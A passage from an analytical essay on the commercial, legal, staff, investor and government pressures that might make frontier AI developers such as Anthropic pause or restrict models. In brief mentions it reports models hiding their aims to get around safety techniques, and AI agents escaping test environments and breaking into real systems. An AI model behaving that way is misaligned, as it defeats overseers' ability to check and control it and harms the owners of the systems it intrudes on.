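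The contracts push developers to grow faster. Anthropic must pay about 70% of the $630 billion that Tully counts, or $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. Assuming equal payments over ten years, that would be $44 billion a year. Anthropic earned about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and it told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet these commitments. A six-week delay would change little, but a pause of a year or more would cut the company's income while most of its bills continued.

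### Customers and public opinion

Business customers could put real pressure on Anthropic, since many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of its revenue in 2025, according to 龙. Either could have demanded stricter safety rules and expected Anthropic to consider the demand seriously.

So far customers seem to care more about how well the models work. In September 2025 Anthropic had 950 customers that paid more than $100,000 a year. Tully reports that it had 11,900, about twelve times as many, by the time of the prospectus. In between, the company withdrew its promise to pause and began a public fight with the Pentagon. Nobody can say how many more customers it might have gained otherwise.

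Anthropic's growth then slowed but remained fast. Its revenue rose 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $16.8 billion, after more than doubling in the previous quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) blames models that users disliked, problems with customer data retention and a strong competing model from OpenAI. He also mentions claims that demand is seasonal. Some customers may also have hesitated because Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into real computer systems. The revenue figures don't show how much each of these factors contributed.

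Anthropic is also trying to make it harder for its customers to leave. According to Kahn, it offers lower prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum payment. Such a customer would have to keep paying after a scandal unless the contract allowed it to cancel.

Individual users can cancel more easily, but a scandal may also attract them, as Grok's did in its first weeks. Public anger also tends to come late. In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025), who worked on safety at TikTok, compares recent outrage over chatbots and teenagers with the 2018 backlash against social media companies. She argues that both times the public reacted to failures that companies could have foreseen, and that retrofitting safety costs far more than designing it in. That should encourage developers to act early, but doing so saves money only if they would otherwise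 have had to fix the problem later.

### Staff

Employees have sometimes objected before any harm was visible. In 2018 thousands of Google staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Although no law required it, Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Google removed the weapons commitment in February 2025, when other AI companies were already working with the military.

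Staff can also defeat people who are supposed to restrain the company. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier, offered to hire him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him there. He returned within five days. The board had not named a dangerous model or a safety failure, so the episode is weak evidence of how staff would react to a pause. But the board existed to put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit, and it could not sustain its decision under combined pressure from employees and Microsoft.

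Many employees also own shares whose value depends on fast growth, which gives them a financial reason to oppose delays that some of them want for safety reasons. Anthropic's employees will receive a special class of shares that carry voting rights only on limited matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that chooses most of the company's directors. The founders and employees could use this influence to protect a cautious decision or to reverse it.

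Staff know about a model months before the public does, and developers compete fiercely for experienced researchers. A threat to resign can therefore matter before customers and journalists know about the model. The threat works best if many people agree on the danger, but the evidence about future risks is often too uncertain to produce that agreement.

### Investors

US securities law requires a company listing its shares to tell investors about risks that could seriously affect its business, even if they haven't happened yet. Anthropic used about 69,800 words to describe these risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

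Anthropic admitted that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also reports more specific warnings. The company's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by hiding their aims, so it may become less able to measure how well they follow human intentions. Claude also writes a growing share of the company's code and does some of its safety research, and a misbehaving model could undermine that research.

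A warning like this also protects the company, because shareholders who lose money will find it harder to sue if the prospectus described the danger in advance. Lawyers therefore have reason to include everything. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Investors read the warnings and still bought more than $81 billion of shares three weeks later.

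Those investors have little power to change how Anthropic behaves. A company controlled by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on matters put to ordinary shareholders, and the trust appoints the majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh profit against the company's stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The founders can therefore make a safety decision that loses money, or ignore shareholders who want more caution, without fear of a hostile shareholder vote.

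Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI development, and that it will slow down only if the whole industry does. A month after he wrote this, Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks, apparently without waiting for other developers. The second part of his reading was therefore too strict for short delays, but it may still be right about long ones.

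### Insurers

Insurers set the price of a policy before any harm occurs, so they have to estimate the risk. In theory they could charge a careless AI developer more, or refuse to cover it unless it improved its security. Fire insurers similarly charge less for buildings with sprinklers.

The largest AI risks may be too large to insure. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors a catastrophic incident might be more than any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. Insurers also need past losses to set a price, and there has been no AI catastrophe. Smaller losses, such as those from privacy breaches, are easier to insure, but cheaper cover for those gives a developer no reason to delay a model that might cause a catastrophe.

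Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover. An exclusion leaves the loss with the developer or its customer and doesn't make either of them reduce the danger. It may still affect developers indirectly if uninsured business customers ask them for stronger guarantees. There is no well-documented case of an insurer making a frontier developer withhold or restrict a model.

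Congress dealt with a similar gap in nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy private insurance and limited their liability for an accident. This allowed the industry to grow and gave insurers a permanent role in it. An equivalent law for AI could give insurers more influence, although limiting liability would also reduce what a careless developer stood to lose.

### Laws on frontier AI

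California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers even if no one has been harmed. A large developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The fine alone can't worry a company of that size, but a public finding that it broke its own safety rules might.

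New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires safety frameworks. It gives developers 72 hours to report serious incidents and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so New York has not yet enforced it.

A law that enforces a company's own promises can encourage it to promise less. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. It gave other reasons for the change, which may well be the real ones. But by then a firm promise in a safety framework carried a legal risk it had not carried in 2023. Legislators could avoid the problem by setting a minimum standard themselves.

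The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission test general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported that month. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue was less than $140 million for 2025 but almost $1 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Losing access to the European market could cost even more.

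The Commission may soon use these powers against leading developers for the first time. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Commission has no power over such tests because the Act exempts research.

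The reported investigations involve real intrusions, but the Commission would not have to wait for a catastrophe to act, so the AI Act reaches further than the pressures that changed Pornhub and Reddit. However, regulators learned about these incidents partly because the developers described them publicly, and a company that expects an investigation after every disclosure may disclose only what the law requires.

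### Lawsuits and the Meta settlement

Lawsuits can produce quick changes when a product has an identifiable victim. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. Within about a week the company said it would add parental controls. Like Character.AI's first measures, this change was fairly small and left the main product in place.

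State attorneys general have much more bargaining power than a single family. In 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17.1 billion to settle claims by 52 states and territories that it had deliberately addicted children to Facebook and Instagram and hidden the risks. It settled on what would have been the fifth day of a trial planned for six weeks (Davy, 2026, *Meta's $17B Child Safety Deal Puts Heat On Congress To Act*). The settlement is 17,100 times the maximum fine under SB 53.

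The settlement also requires Meta to set daily time limits for young users by default, block notifications at night, interrupt endless scrolling, check ages and strengthen parental controls. About half of US states have passed laws with similar requirements, and industry groups are challenging many of them as violations of free speech. Courts could still strike down those laws, but Meta has agreed to the measures by contract.

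About $5 billion of the payment depends on whether several of Meta's competitors adopt similar measures, whereas a conventional fine concerns only the company that pays it.

Kandi Parsons, a children's privacy lawyer, told Law360 that the terms could become something of an industry standard. She also pointed out that attorneys general in states without an online safety law can use general laws against unfair and deceptive practices. Virginia and Oregon are relying on such laws in their suits over Grok, and other states could bring similar claims against a frontier developer.

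The Meta case reached this point only after many years of complaints about social media and children. The states could point to young users who had already been harmed, and to what the company allegedly knew about the harm. A model that might help an attacker shut down a power grid has no victims yet, and a court would struggle to put a value on the danger. Attorneys general may sue over a false safety claim before a disaster, but they probably could not win billions for a risk alone.

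### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose. It objected in particular to mass surveillance of Americans and to weapons that operate without human control. In February, as Nolan reports, President Trump announced that he had ordered the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work.

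Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In August a federal district court largely agreed, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its freedom of speech. In September a divided panel of the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation. By the time it filed its prospectus, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

In the history of voluntary bans, governments have usually pressed companies to restrict more, as when European ministers threatened Facebook and Twitter with laws for removing too little terrorist propaganda. In this dispute, the US government punished Anthropic for restricting too much. Companies and officials were also arguing about what the models might do in future, since the Pentagon could act without showing that Anthropic's limits had harmed an operation.

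Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" even if it won. According to Nolan, customers might delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. The effect does not show up in total sales. Rijo puts the company's revenue at $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, which began after the president's order. Rapid growth in commercial sales may have hidden a loss. A developer that relied more heavily on government contracts would have lost much more money by the same refusal.

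A serious argument supports the government's position. Voters can remove a president but have no say over Anthropic's terms of use, and a military supplier that decides which lawful operations to support takes on a public role. The Electronic Frontier Foundation made a similar complaint about Visa and Mastercard when they cut off Pornhub. But the government could have bought from another company without penalising Anthropic further. The penalties, which the district court treated as punishment for the company's views, are the part of the dispute most likely to discourage other developers from setting their own limits.

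Anthropic lost government business by keeping these limits, in the same month that it withdrew its promise to pause. The government was only one customer, though a powerful one, while a long pause would have affected every customer and let competitors move ahead. A developer may therefore be firm about how people use a model and still be unwilling to stop building the next one.

### The pressures side by side

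| Pressure | Effect on platforms | Effect on AI developers | Can it act before harm occurs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card companies | Strong on Pornhub, Civitai and game shops, but not on Facebook | Weak on developers that sell mainly to businesses, and no visible action over Grok | Rarely |
| Cloud providers and chip makers | Occasional, as when Amazon dropped Parler | Great power but little reason to use it, and fixed contracts that reward growth | Yes, but no known case |
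| Press and public opinion | Fast bans where the cost was low | Quick limits on single features, slower changes to main products | Rarely |
| Customers | Advertisers left YouTube in 2017 | Free to leave, but apparently more concerned with performance | Rarely |
| Staff | Little visible role in the bans | Sometimes strong, both for and against restraint | Yes |
| Investors | Little visible role in the bans | Long lists of risks, but few votes at Anthropic | Yes, mainly through disclosure |
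| Insurers | Little visible role in the bans | Exclusions and limited cover, with no documented effect on a release | In theory |
| Legislators and regulators | Strong in Europe over terrorist propaganda | Reporting duties in the US, and larger EU powers that are still untested | Yes |
| Lawsuits and attorneys general | $17.1 billion and product changes from Meta | Some quick changes after deaths, with the state cases over Grok undecided | Mainly over false safety claims |
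| Government as a customer | No role in the bans | Punished Anthropic for limiting military use | Yes, but against restraint |
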